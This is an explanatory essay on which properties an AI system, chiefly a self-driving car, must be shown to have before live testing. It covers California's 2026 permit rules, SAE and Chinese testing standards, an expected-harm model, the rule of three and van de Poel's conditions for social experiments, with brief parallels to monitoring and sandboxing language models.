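# What must be verified before an AI system is tested in a live environment

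## What counts as a live test, and what comes before it?

Developers of self-driving cars, medical software and language models test their systems in stages. They start in simulation or on stored data, move to controlled conditions, and finish with a live test among people and equipment outside the test. The live stage carries most of the risk, because a mistake there can injure a stranger or damage someone else's property. It is also hard to skip, because streets, hospitals and company networks contain situations that nobody thought to reproduce in the laboratory. Someone therefore has to decide which properties to verify before the live stage and which to improve during it.

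In July 2025 a prototype of the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV fitted with a self-driving system from the company Nuro, was driving itself around a closed circuit in Las Vegas. Lucid (2025) announced that Uber would offer rides in such cars from the following year, so at some point the car had to leave the circuit for a public street. An engineer approving that first trip would want to know whether the car keeps to its lane and notices pedestrians, whether the person behind the wheel can take control in time, and what the car will do if its software freezes while that person is looking away.

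The engineer cannot require all the evidence of safety before road testing begins, though, because some of it can only come from road tests. According to Lucid, the argument that the finished robotaxi is safe would rest on simulation, closed-course tests and supervised road tests. The engineer needs enough evidence to justify the first supervised trip, which is much less than a taxi service would require.

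### Where a failure can go

The simplest way to sort tests is by whom a failure can affect. A *lab test* takes place in simulation, on stored data or in an isolated computing environment, so a failure affects nobody outside it. A *closed-course test* is a physical test on a track or another site closed to the public. It can still hurt the people taking part. *Automated Driving System Test Facility Safety Practices*, a guide from the engineering body SAE International, warns that self-driving cars bring hazards to a test site beyond those of ordinary vehicle development. In a *live test*, the system's actions can affect people or systems that are not part of the test.

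Read literally, "can" would make almost every test live, since a car on a track can in principle go through the fence. It is more useful to classify tests by what protects outsiders. A fence keeps them out of the car's range without anyone having to act, as long as it holds. On a public street, pedestrians are within range the whole time, and their protection is a *safety driver*, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the automated vehicle and has to notice every problem and take over. A safety driver makes the test safer, but it is still a live test. In its 2015 guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads, SAE International assumes some human supervision in every such test, even of a car that its makers intend to drive everywhere by itself.

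The type of site is not a reliable guide to whether a test is live. The same SAE guidelines use the term "mixed traffic" for active public roads and also for closed campuses such as ports, factories and military bases, wherever a test could injure road users or damage their property. Even in a gated port, a dock worker crossing the yard has not agreed to take part in a test. The law, however, often defines testing by location. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January 2026 draft of the state motor vehicle department's rules for self-driving cars, defines "testing" as operation on public roads, including streets and public parking facilities. A trial in a private port may therefore fall outside the state's definition and still be live. Conversely, a test on a street that police have closed and cleared of people for the night is closer to a track test.

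### Terms for what comes before

A *precondition* is a property that a developer must show has reached a stated level before a live test may begin. For example, California's draft bars a manufacturer from testing a vehicle on public roads until it has tested the vehicle under controlled conditions that imitate, as closely as practicable, each set of conditions the vehicle will meet there, and has reasonably concluded that driving in those conditions is safe. This clause leaves that conclusion to the manufacturer. SAE's looser guidelines presume that a prototype fit for the road has passed laboratory tests, closed-course tests or both.

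A *field-tuned property* may be below its final level when live testing begins, and the developer improves it using the test results. How neatly a robotaxi pulls up beside its passenger is probably a field-tuned property, as long as the car does not endanger cyclists by stopping in front of them.

The next few terms come from the car industry. The *operational design domain* is the conditions an automated driving system was designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, adds that the domain can depend on whether certain kinds of traffic are present. A car designed for dry city streets is outside its domain when heavy rain starts, even if it is still on a city street.

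Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who draws such a limit must show that the car drives safely inside the domain, that it detects when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. If the evidence for safe driving inside the domain is too thin, the guidance suggests narrowing the domain further. The engineer in Las Vegas could do this by holding the first road tests on dry days if nobody can yet show that the car copes with rain.

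*Fallback* is what a person or system does to keep things safe when the automated system fails or leaves its design conditions. For example, if the system is not designed for rain, the safety driver takes the wheel when rain starts. A *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that a person or the system brings the vehicle to when it cannot or should not continue its trip, such as parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. California's draft has a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for a driverless car that stops in an active traffic lane and stays there until somebody retrieves it or drives it away.

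A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use. For a first supervised road test, it might argue that certain errors by the car are acceptable because the safety driver can always correct them, and then present measurements of how quickly drivers do so. The stated use matters because an argument that holds with someone in the driver's seat may fail when the car is driverless. California's draft lists fourteen core elements of a safety case and applies four of them, including remote assistance and dealings with emergency crews, only to driverless testing and commercial deployment.

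### The stages in three fields

Cars, drugs and language models all pass through a sequence of this sort, under different names.

| Order | Cars | Drugs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation | Laboratory and animal tests | Evaluation |
| 2 | Track | Phase 1 | Internal deployment |
| 3 | Road with a safety driver | Phase 2 | Limited access |
| 4 | Road without a safety driver | Phase 3 | General release |
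| 5 | Commercial service | Monitoring after approval | |

California now requires part of the sequence in the first column. Its new framework requires companies to test with human safety drivers, then without them, before deployment, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The stages for drugs follow *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020). In the last column, internal deployment means use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, and limited access means use by selected outsiders.

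The rows give only the order of stages within each field. A car on a test track is not yet near the public, whereas a drug in phase 1 is already being given to people. Park and colleagues, who worked at IBM, propose a parallel set of phases for medical AI, but their phase 1 doesn't carry the same risk as a phase 1 drug trial, where a failure can poison a volunteer. It consists mostly of adjusting the algorithm on a computer and watching clinicians use it on hypothetical cases, so a failure spoils only an exercise.

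Drug trials also fit the definition of a live test less neatly than road tests do, because a phase 1 volunteer, unlike a pedestrian near a test car, is part of the test and has agreed to be. The move from animal to human testing is still comparable. Before it, a failure means the developer loses a compound, but afterward a failure can harm a person's health. For deciding what to verify first, that move is equivalent to taking a car from the test track onto public roads.

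Developers often continue earlier stages of testing after they begin later ones. In November 2025 Lucid (2025) planned closed-course tests and supervised road tests for the same months. Lucid (2026) then announced that the cars had begun driving themselves on public roads in December, with operators supervising, in a programme that also included simulation and track tests. This seems sensible, because new software can change how a car behaves, and its makers may well want to test the new behaviour on a track before they try it in traffic. California's draft requires a manufacturer to state the software version of each vehicle it registers for testing. "Before the live test" is therefore best read as "before this version does this task in these conditions", and a developer may have to pass the same checks many times.

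### Borderline cases

The Lucid cars were on public roads before they drove themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported in October that people were driving the equipped cars manually. Suppose Nuro's software was running during those trips and the car only recorded what the software would have done, an arrangement known as shadow mode. A wrong decision by the software would then have affected nobody, so the trips would not have been a live test of the software. They were still a live test of the hardware, because a badly mounted roof sensor can fall into traffic whoever is steering. Since one trip can be live for one part of a system and not for another, it helps to ask about each part separately.

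Testing a system among a company's own employees is sometimes a safe middle ground, but it can still expose the public to the system. In 2026, selected Uber employees could summon a Lucid Gravity robotaxi in San Francisco, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The Next Web's headline, *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*, accurately describes the passengers, but the cars also drove among pedestrians who had no connection with Uber.

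Much the same is true when an AI company's staff use an unreleased model on company systems. A failure affects only the testers if the model can do nothing but answer their questions on a machine they wipe afterwards. The test is live, even if nobody outside the company has seen the model, once it can edit code that customers depend on or delete the files of a colleague who isn't part of the test. Most internal use probably falls between these two cases, and where it falls depends on what the model has permission to change.

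The last case is an evaluation inside a sandbox, a computing environment built to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, whose computer turns out to be online. The developers planned a lab test, but by the definition above it was a live test from the first command, because the model's actions could reach other people's machines, whether or not the model used the connection. The definition identifies tests that need preconditions, without assigning blame. A test that became live by accident has probably met none of those preconditions, so the sandbox's isolation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

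### What "capable" covers

The engineer in Las Vegas had to consider more than the AI's capability, because what happens to the pedestrian depends on what the AI does, what its supervisors and their equipment do, and what is in place in case both fail. Preconditions can apply to any of the three.

The first, and most familiar, covers whether the car stays in its lane, yields and recognises a red light. The second covers the people and machinery around the AI. California's draft requires a test driver to hold the right class of licence, watch both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. The manufacturer must also certify to the state that the driver is competent. The equipment for taking over belongs here too, because even a skilled driver can do little if the steering wheel does not respond. The third covers the car's ability to stop safely by itself, a rehearsed plan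 for responding to an incident, and money to compensate people who are harmed. California's draft asks for evidence that the manufacturer can pay five million dollars in damages.

Good evidence about one of the three is of little use in judging the others. SAE International (2016) defines driving and fallback as distinct functions of driving automation, and a system that can perform the first cannot necessarily perform the second. Its example is a level 3 system, which does all of the driving within its domain but relies on a person who is ready to step in. Such a system might drive without a fault for months and still need that person the first time a component breaks, and its driving record would not show whether the person was ready.

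The division also applies outside cars. For a language model with access to a company's computers, the second part is whether monitoring software and the staff who read its alerts can stop the model in time. The third is whether anyone can cancel the model's passwords and restore what it deleted. In a drug trial, the second part is the clinic's ability to notice and treat a bad reaction.

Strength in one part of a system can make up for weakness in another, up to a point. A developer may therefore put a car on the road with a safety driver before the car is good enough to drive alone, but removing the driver changes what the rest of the system has to do. Kothari, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, reported on 24 November 2026 that the Lucid cars had begun tests in the San Francisco Bay Area with no human supervisor on board. According to Nuro, a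 remote assistant monitors each car when it runs without a driver. Under the definitions in California's draft, a remote assistant may advise the car, give it a new goal or tell it to reach a minimal risk condition, but may not steer or brake, so the car has to find a safe place and stop there by itself.

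## What makes a property a precondition instead of something to tune in the field?

The engineer in Las Vegas could list a hundred properties that a good self-driving car should have. Five criteria seem plausible for deciding which ones must be verified before the live test. A property might be a precondition because its failure would do severe or irreversible harm, because a supervisor could not catch the failure in time, because the safety of the live test depends on the property, because the developer can measure it well enough beforehand, or because the people exposed have not consented.

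Severity and catchability trade off against each other, so neither alone is much of a guide to whether a property is a precondition. Reliance comes closest to being sufficient by itself. Measurability has more to do with where the developer should check the property, and a lack of consent mostly raises the level the property must reach.

### A simple model of expected harm

A rough formula makes the trade-off easier to see:

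expected harm = exposures × failure rate × share not caught × harm per failure

Exposures are the occasions when something can go wrong, such as miles driven or patients treated. The failure rate is the number of failures per exposure. The share not caught is the fraction of failures that nobody corrects before they do damage, and harm per failure is the average damage an uncaught failure does.

In a hypothetical test, a fleet drives 50,000 miles and its software makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles, or 50 in total. Safety drivers who catch 99% of these errors would miss 0.5 on average, while drivers who catch only 20% would miss 40.

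| Errors per mile (invented) | Share caught | Errors in 50,000 miles | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 50 | 40 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 20% | 0.625 | 0.5 |

With the poor drivers, the software would have to become eighty times more reliable to bring the last column back to 0.5. The share of failures that drivers catch can therefore matter more than the failure rate. Small changes in that share matter most when it is high, because harm depends on the failures drivers miss. A drop from 99% caught to 98% doubles the harm, while a drop from 20% to 19% hardly changes it.

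The model is crude in at least two ways. Its terms are not independent, since a driver who has seen no errors for weeks may stop watching closely, so better software could lower the share of errors the driver catches. The calculation also has to be done separately for each kind of failure, because an average catch rate can conceal a failure that drivers never catch. Suppose the average is 97%, but one of the 50 errors is a sudden swerve that no driver could correct. That swerve alone adds one uncaught error, about twice as many as the other 49 together.

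### Conditions for experimenting on the public

The model also requires failure rates, which may be unknown when a technology is new. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. He considers introducing such a technology into society a social experiment, even if nobody planned it as one.

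Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Developers can easily change a technology early on, before they know its social effects, but by the time they know them, society has come to depend on the technology and changing it is hard. Van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it. Most other attempts to escape the dilemma try to predict the effects better, but he thinks prediction will always leave surprises.

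To decide when such an experiment is acceptable, he went through the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the main section of the American Common Rule, which are all codes for research on human subjects. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics, then rewrote them as sixteen conditions for technology, where risks are often collective and sometimes unknown.

| Principle | Conditions |
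|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with regard for privacy. 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop. 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Deliberate scaling up, to limit harm and improve learning. 6. A flexible set-up, without lock-in. 7. No weakening of society's resilience. |
| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit. 9. A clear division of responsibilities. |
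| Respect for autonomy | 10. Information for the subjects. 11. Approval by democratically legitimised bodies. 12. Influence for the subjects over the experiment. 13. A way for subjects to withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion of vulnerable people, or extra protection or benefit for them. 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits. 16. Reversal of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation. |

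Several of these conditions correspond to terms in the model. Monitoring and the ability to stop raise the share of failures caught, and deliberate scaling up keeps exposures low at first. Condition 8 replaces the usual requirement for a favourable benefit-to-risk ratio, because nobody yet knows enough to calculate one.

Van de Poel regards all sixteen conditions as obligations that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and warns against using them as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog essay on the framework, points out that this leaves open whether some conditions are essential to any legitimate experiment and whether others may give way for the sake of progress. An engineer needs to know which conditions cannot give way on the day of the test. Monitoring and the ability to stop are strong candidates for preconditions, since without them nobody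 would find out in time that the other protections had failed.

Other critics object to the word "experiment". *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (Peterson, 2017) criticises three possible motives for using it, and *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) mentions the complaint that it stretches the concept too far to be analytically useful. This may be a fair point about a smartphone launch, but it has less force against a road test, in which a company plans the trips, records the data and can call the cars back.

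In an ordinary experiment, the researcher leaves the set-up alone once the trial has begun. Kroes (2015) objects in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that engineers who redesign a system during its trial change the thing they are studying, so it is no longer clear what they have learned about which system. This objection does apply to road tests, and tuning any property in the field raises it. If Nuro's engineers changed the car's merging behavior every Friday, after a year of testing they would have only a week's evidence about each version.

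### Severe and irreversible failures

Some failures do little harm even when they are frequent and uncaught. If the 40 uncaught errors in the example were missed turns, they would delay the passengers, and the developer could reasonably fix the navigation during the road test. If they were failures to notice a pedestrian, a single one could kill someone.

Severity alone cannot make a property a precondition, though. Almost any error in traffic could be fatal if nobody corrected it, so if severity were enough, the car would have to be fit to drive unsupervised before its first supervised trip.

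Irreversible harm is a special problem because tuning requires a second attempt. Kroes notes that stopping an experiment does not always restore what was there before, as when engineers load a beam until it buckles. Genetically modified organisms raise the same worry on a larger scale, because a plant that has spread its genes to wild relatives may be impossible to recall. *Division of powers between the EU and the Member States* gives the precautionary argument for strict control of such products, that when the evidence is inconclusive, authorities should act before dangerous and irreversible consequences occur.

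### Supervision and what it relies on

Whether a supervisor can catch a failure depends largely on time. If a car takes four seconds to drift into the next lane and the driver needs two seconds to notice and steer back, the developer can probably tune lane-keeping on the road. If the car swerves across the line in half a second, even a skilled driver can't react in time, so the developer has to make such swerves very rare before the test. The same applies to an AI agent that can delete a database before anyone can read the alert.

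Supervision also requires that the brake pedal override the software, that the driver be awake, and that the recording equipment work so that people can learn from the errors. In the invented example, good drivers let 0.5 errors through, but all 50 would get through if the override failed for the whole test. Because an override failure removes the protection against every type of error, rather than adding one type as a steering software failure does, a working override is a precondition even if its failure is very unlikely.

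Kroes cites the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster as a case in which a system's unexpected behaviour disrupted the means of controlling it. For a self-driving car, this suggests checking that whatever freezes the driving software cannot also disable the override. Staff may also hesitate to press a working stop button, for example because a launch date is close, so van de Poel's third condition requires willingness to stop as well as the ability.

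### What the developer can check beforehand

Measurability is an odd criterion for choosing preconditions, because a danger can be hard to measure and still be serious. A developer who verified only the easily measured properties before release could test a car's headlights thoroughly and leave its worst problems unexamined. Measurability can determine where to test a property. If a track test would reveal a dangerous fault, the developer has no good reason to look for it among pedestrians. This is van de Poel's first condition, which requires laboratory and field tests before a technology is tried in society at large.

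The European Union's directive on releasing GMOs, 2001/18/EC, applies this idea in stages. Its preamble accepts that developing new products usually requires release at the research stage. It then sets out a "step by step" principle, under which "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually", but only if evaluation of the earlier steps, as regards health and the environment, "indicates that the next step can be taken". No such product may go on the market without satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that it could affect.

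In *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, von Kries and Winter write that the principle requires applicants to produce knowledge about a risk at a stage before the one at which the risk can do damage. This is close to a definition of a precondition. They conclude that the applicant must supply the evidence, and that if the science is not ready to provide it, the authority must refuse permission. They also conclude that an authority cannot rely on monitoring after approval to settle a well-founded suspicion that an earlier test could have settled.

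They also reject the argument that a system is ready because nobody noticed any harm at the previous stage. That counts as evidence only if the earlier stage tested for the harm in question. Ten thousand miles without incident in dry weather would not show that a car can handle rain, and a month without complaints about a hospital's software would show little if nobody had checked it for errors.

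The principle has limited force in European law because it appears in the directive's preamble, where it guides interpretation but is not a separate requirement for permission. Austria, however, made it a binding requirement in national law. Von Kries and Winter also found that authorities had no power to order a test solely to produce information for the next stage. An applicant could therefore complete one stage without learning what the next would require, and then be refused at that next stage.

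The lawyers' 2011 comparison with other countries suggests that testing in stages achieves little without a standard for moving from one stage to the next. China prescribed three stages of field testing but judged the results by vague criteria. The United States had the principle in a guidance paper, and Brazil did not have it. The lawyers thought none of the three had become as cautious as the European Union.

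An available measurement may also be inadequate. Mollen describes this problem for language models, whose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) may cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test, under conditions unlike real use. Benchmarks may not measure what they are named after, such as fairness, and they cannot measure effects on society, such as lost jobs. A high score would satisfy a precondition only if the developer could explain why it should carry over to the live test.

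### Counting clean trials

The most obvious way to measure a failure rate is to run many trials and count the failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance:

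(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If a car drives 3,000 miles without a certain error, we can be 95% confident that it makes that error less than once per 1,000 miles on average. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would take more error-free miles.

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that results do not affect one another, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. A thousand laps of one dry track are closer to one trial repeated than to a thousand independent trials. In a mailing-list exchange, Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini on a further assumption, that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly, then, a software update resets the count to zero unless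 the developer can argue that the update could not have affected the property.

Kalra and Paddock applied the exact form of this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Less serious crashes are more common, so bounding their rate takes far fewer miles. Police and insurers receive reports of about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three gives a corresponding distance of about 1.6 million miles.

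Even good cars will probably kill someone eventually, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive before its death rate is known to within 20%. If the true rate equals the rate for human drivers, the fleet must drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE, criticizes estimates in the billions of miles for relying on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also seems weak against the estimate of 8.8 billion, since the expected number of deaths in that calculation is 96 and Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only above 30.

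The *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* exchange contains a more practical challenge to the assumption of only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to begin, because putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a far larger live test than the one the evidence was supposed to justify.

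Counting alone therefore cannot rule out rare failures beforehand, and a minimum test mileage, such as California's, can rule out only fairly common ones. Counting is much more useful for checking the things a supervised test relies on. Suppose the engineer triggers 300 faults on a closed course, without warning, and the safety drivers correct every one. By the rule of three, they miss fewer than about 1%, which is the good case in the first table. If they caught only 20%, the developer would need about 240,000 error-free miles to show that the software was reliable enough to give the same protection.

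The 300 trials are still weaker evidence than they look, because drivers on a track probably expect something to go wrong, and because thirty faults put to each of ten drivers are not 300 independent trials. But the trials can be run within days, and they test the term that most influences the model's result.

### People who have not agreed

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in a 1983 textbook. They wanted informed consent to be the main test of such experiments. If engineers could not identify the individuals concerned, a group with similar interests and exposure would consent for them.

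Van de Poel finds individual consent unworkable for new technology. Nobody can trace everyone a technology might affect, and requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto something that might benefit millions. The information a rational person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. He therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimised body. The conditions on influence, withdrawal, vulnerable people and fairness are meant to stop a majority from imposing the risks on a few.

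The right to withdraw is hard to offer on a public street, because residents could leave the experiment only by avoiding the street. In the dissertation *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) argues that researchers in real-world settings often cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the research, and that such tests need new norms. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) notes that private companies' tests often escape the ethics review a university study would face. Mollen finds no difference in risk that would justify this, and cites the pedestrian killed by an experimental Uber car, but concedes that there is little evidence on whether ethics review prevents such harm.

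Outsiders' lack of consent is a reason to set a higher required level for whatever protects them. An employee in the passenger seat can agree to some hard braking if the company explains the risk and leaves a real choice. The developer can't make the same agreement with a cyclist in the next lane, even though an injury to either would count the same in the model. But lack of consent doesn't determine which properties should be preconditions. A driver stuck behind a hesitant test car hasn't agreed to the delay either, and nobody would make perfect merging a precondition for that reason.

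### Hard cases

It is more accurate to attach preconditions to levels of a property than to whole properties, because the same property can be partly a precondition and partly something to tune in the field. For example, before a self-driving car's first trip, it must be able to stop within a stated distance whenever the software or the driver commands a stop, at every speed and on every surface in the test. How smoothly it slows down for a red light can be tuned later using passengers' comments.

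The two levels partly overlap. Engineers who make the braking gentler may lengthen the stopping distance, so they need to repeat the stopping test afterward. Comfort also has a minimum, because a car that often brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

A property is a harder case when it is essential but can only be observed in the field. For example, the whole test relies on safety drivers staying alert, but no track session can show how alert they will be after six weeks of uneventful driving in real traffic. A strict reading of the step-by-step principle would forbid the test until somebody had that evidence, which only the test could provide.

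Under the model, a developer can get around this by reducing the exposures while the share caught is unknown. If the fleet drives 500 miles instead of 50,000, the same software makes 0.5 errors on average, and even drivers who catch only 20% let 0.4 through, slightly fewer than good drivers do over the full distance. The developer can record the drivers' reactions during those miles and lengthen the test if those reactions stay good. Before the test starts, the developer must therefore limit its size and have a working way to measure alertness. Unforeseen failures call for similar limits, although a developer cannot plan a measurement for them.

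Small exposures do not help when one failure could be catastrophic and impossible to contain. For example, an organism that reproduces may spread after a single escape. If developers can neither measure such a risk beforehand nor catch the failure, it makes sense to change the design or the test until they can do one or the other.

### The cost of waiting

Meeting preconditions takes time, and if the finished system would save lives, some people may die because of the delay. Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* makes this argument about self-driving cars. Safety activists had called for a ban on road tests until the United States had detailed national rules. The paper responds that regulators usually base such rules on technical standards from private bodies, and that many of these standards will probably need road tests to validate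 them. A ban would therefore delay both the standards and the safer cars.

The possible gains are large. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and human error caused more than 90% of crashes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new system would prevent 1,200 deaths a year. If a precondition delayed it by a month, 100 people would die whom the system would have saved. A month-long check that lowered the expected deaths in the test by a hundredth would do far more harm than good. The argument is strongest against requiring proof that the car kills less often than human drivers do, because no developer could provide that proof before road testing.

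The argument about delay is weaker against the preconditions that the model supports. Three hundred takeovers on a track take days, and the rest of the company can keep working meanwhile, so the launch may not be delayed at all. The 1,200 lives also have to be multiplied by the chance that the system will work as hoped, which the tests are meant to find out. Finally, a pedestrian who dies in a test gains nothing from the later safety of others, and van de Poel's condition of a fair distribution is meant to stop a developer from trading one for the other.

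The Reason Foundation article draws on a panel held by the American road safety regulator, where the chair of an SAE committee said that carmakers had long tested prototypes on public roads. He added that trained people usually did the steering, accelerating and braking in those tests. The tests therefore offer little reassurance about a car whose software does all three.

The objection does give regulators a reason to ask how long each requirement takes and how much harm it prevents. Kalra and Paddock want rules that can change as the technology develops. Such rules would let a regulator drop a check that took months and never found a fault, or add one after a test revealed a new kind of failure.

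## What must a self-driving car show before it is tested on public roads with a safety driver?

If the engineer in Las Vegas wants to test the car on public streets in California with a safety driver, the manufacturer would need a permit from the state's motor vehicle department, under regulations finalized on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. For this stage, though, most of the detail concerns the driver and the company, and the manufacturer largely judges how well the car itself has to drive.

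### California's permit for testing with a driver

Section 227.18(b) of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text, sets the main requirement for the car. It keeps the January draft's rule that the manufacturer must first test the car under controlled conditions that simulate each operational design domain, and must reasonably determine that the car is safe there. The section doesn't specify which maneuvers to test, how many runs to do or what counts as a pass. For example, a manufacturer that wants its car to drive at night must simulate night driving, but it can choose whether to include pedestrians crossing between intersections.

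The department sees some of the manufacturer's reasoning, because the manufacturer must submit a comprehensive description of its safety case. The department may discuss this description with outside experts. Ten of the fourteen core elements apply to testing with a safety driver.

| Element | What the description covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Use case | How the public will encounter the system, and the likely hazards |
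| 3. System design | How the main parts of the system interact |
| 4. Vehicle integration | Changes to the base vehicle and their effect on its own safety features |
| 5. Validation and verification | Tests, the handling of failed tests, and coverage of known and unknown unsafe scenarios |
| 6. Human-machine interaction | How the system communicates with people where safety is at stake |
| 7. Safety management | Safety policy, promotion, risk management and assurance, with examples of past incidents |
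| 8. Fleet operations and maintenance | Damage, inspections and return to service |
| 10. Incident response | Response plans, rehearsals and investigations |
| 11. Post-crash response | Support for the people involved, and crash data |
| 13. Cybersecurity | The method for managing threats that affect safety |

The other four elements are the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse by passengers and other users. Postponing the last three makes sense, since a safety driver can talk to a police officer or tell a passenger not to touch the steering wheel. Omitting the design domain is odder, because the manufacturer has to simulate that domain before testing on the road. Perhaps the department expects the account of testing to cover it.

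California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department wants a description of the evidence rather than all of it, because the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The department prescribes no standard because it recognizes no single one that covers automated driving. It also removed the word "completed" from the definition of a safety case, since manufacturers refine the argument throughout a system's life. Allowing for revision suits a prototype, whose makers expect to learn from road testing. But a manufacturer could describe a test of driver attention without submitting the results, and a reviewer would have to know to ask for them.

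A safety driver must have held a valid license for three years, have no more than one violation point, and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. A driver who was at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone is ineligible. The manufacturer's training must include behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system.

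On the road, the driver must know the system's limitations and be able to take control immediately. However, the sections on test drivers set no maximum reaction time and do not require the manufacturer to measure how long its drivers stay attentive.

The manufacturer can provide the required five million dollars of financial cover through insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. This cover helps people after a crash, but it is little evidence of how likely a crash is. An insurer might examine the test program before offering a policy, but a company that insures itself does not go through that check.

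### Who chooses the track test

China's national rules leave less to the manufacturer. Under the version that three ministries issued in 2021, an outside testing body tests the car on a closed site before it may go on the road. The general test items are:

- traffic lights, signs and road markings
- road infrastructure and obstacles
- pedestrians and cyclists, both crossing the road and traveling along it
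- surrounding vehicles that speed up, slow down, cut in, pull out or stand still
- takeover by the safety driver
- reducing risk and reaching a minimal risk condition
- emergency avoidance
- locating the vehicle

The 2018 version was more like a driving exam, with fourteen items that included following another car, overtaking, merging, pulling over, emergency braking, and getting through intersections and roundabouts.

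Britain's code of practice for road trials, first published in 2015, asked organizations to complete their own tests on closed roads or tracks and to decide through their own risk management when they had done enough.

A fixed list of tests sets a minimum that developers cannot negotiate, and it covers situations they might overlook, such as roundabouts. But developers know the tests in advance, and a car tuned to pass them may do worse when a pedestrian walks at an unusual angle or carries something large. The British approach lets developers fit the tests to the car, which is useful when one company is testing a slow campus shuttle and another a highway truck, but outsiders then depend on the developer's imagination and honesty. There seems to be no strong reason to choose only one approach, since a regulator could require a short set of common tests and still expect each developer to add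 others for its own design domain.

### What SAE J3018 takes for granted

In its 2015 guidelines, the first edition of the J3018 standard, SAE assumed that laboratory or track tests had already been done. Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* reports that this edition largely left out the role of backup drivers, and that a 2019 revision recommended two people per car, partly so they could keep each other attentive.

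SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), the next revision, is mostly about the driver. It does not cover track tests or tests of single components, and it covers simulation only as a way to train drivers. It also leaves out the collection and retention of performance data, and remote driving, about which its committee thought too little was known to give even preliminary guidance.

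The standard (SAE International, 2020) therefore assumes that developers have already followed a systematic engineering process, used a recognized method to identify hazards, built electronics capable of carrying out the safeguards, and analyzed and tested those safeguards. Because these are only assumptions, a company could follow all of the standard's advice on drivers and still put a badly engineered car on the road.

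Some checks fall within its scope. Developers should test every interface between the prototype's added parts and the original vehicle, and analyze how each could fail. Added software should be monitored or able to diagnose its own faults in safety-critical functions, and developers should verify that this fault detection works before road testing. SAE International accepts shadow mode as an alternative, but the two don't seem equivalent. Shadow mode can reveal that the software would have made a poor decision, but it doesn't show whether the car will detect that its computer has frozen while steering.

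J3018 also has a rule for field-tuned properties, which lets engineers adjust the driving software during a test only after a qualified person has judged that the change poses no unacceptable risk. For example, an engineer who wants the car to merge more assertively must have that change assessed before trying it on the road.

Much of the advice on drivers came from AVSC (2019), a best practice by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. It treats training as a series of gates:

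1. The driver learns to handle the ordinary car, including evasive maneuvers, and passes a written exam and a driving test.
2. The driver studies the automated system and its limits, then practices on a closed course. Trainers introduce faults there that the system cannot handle.
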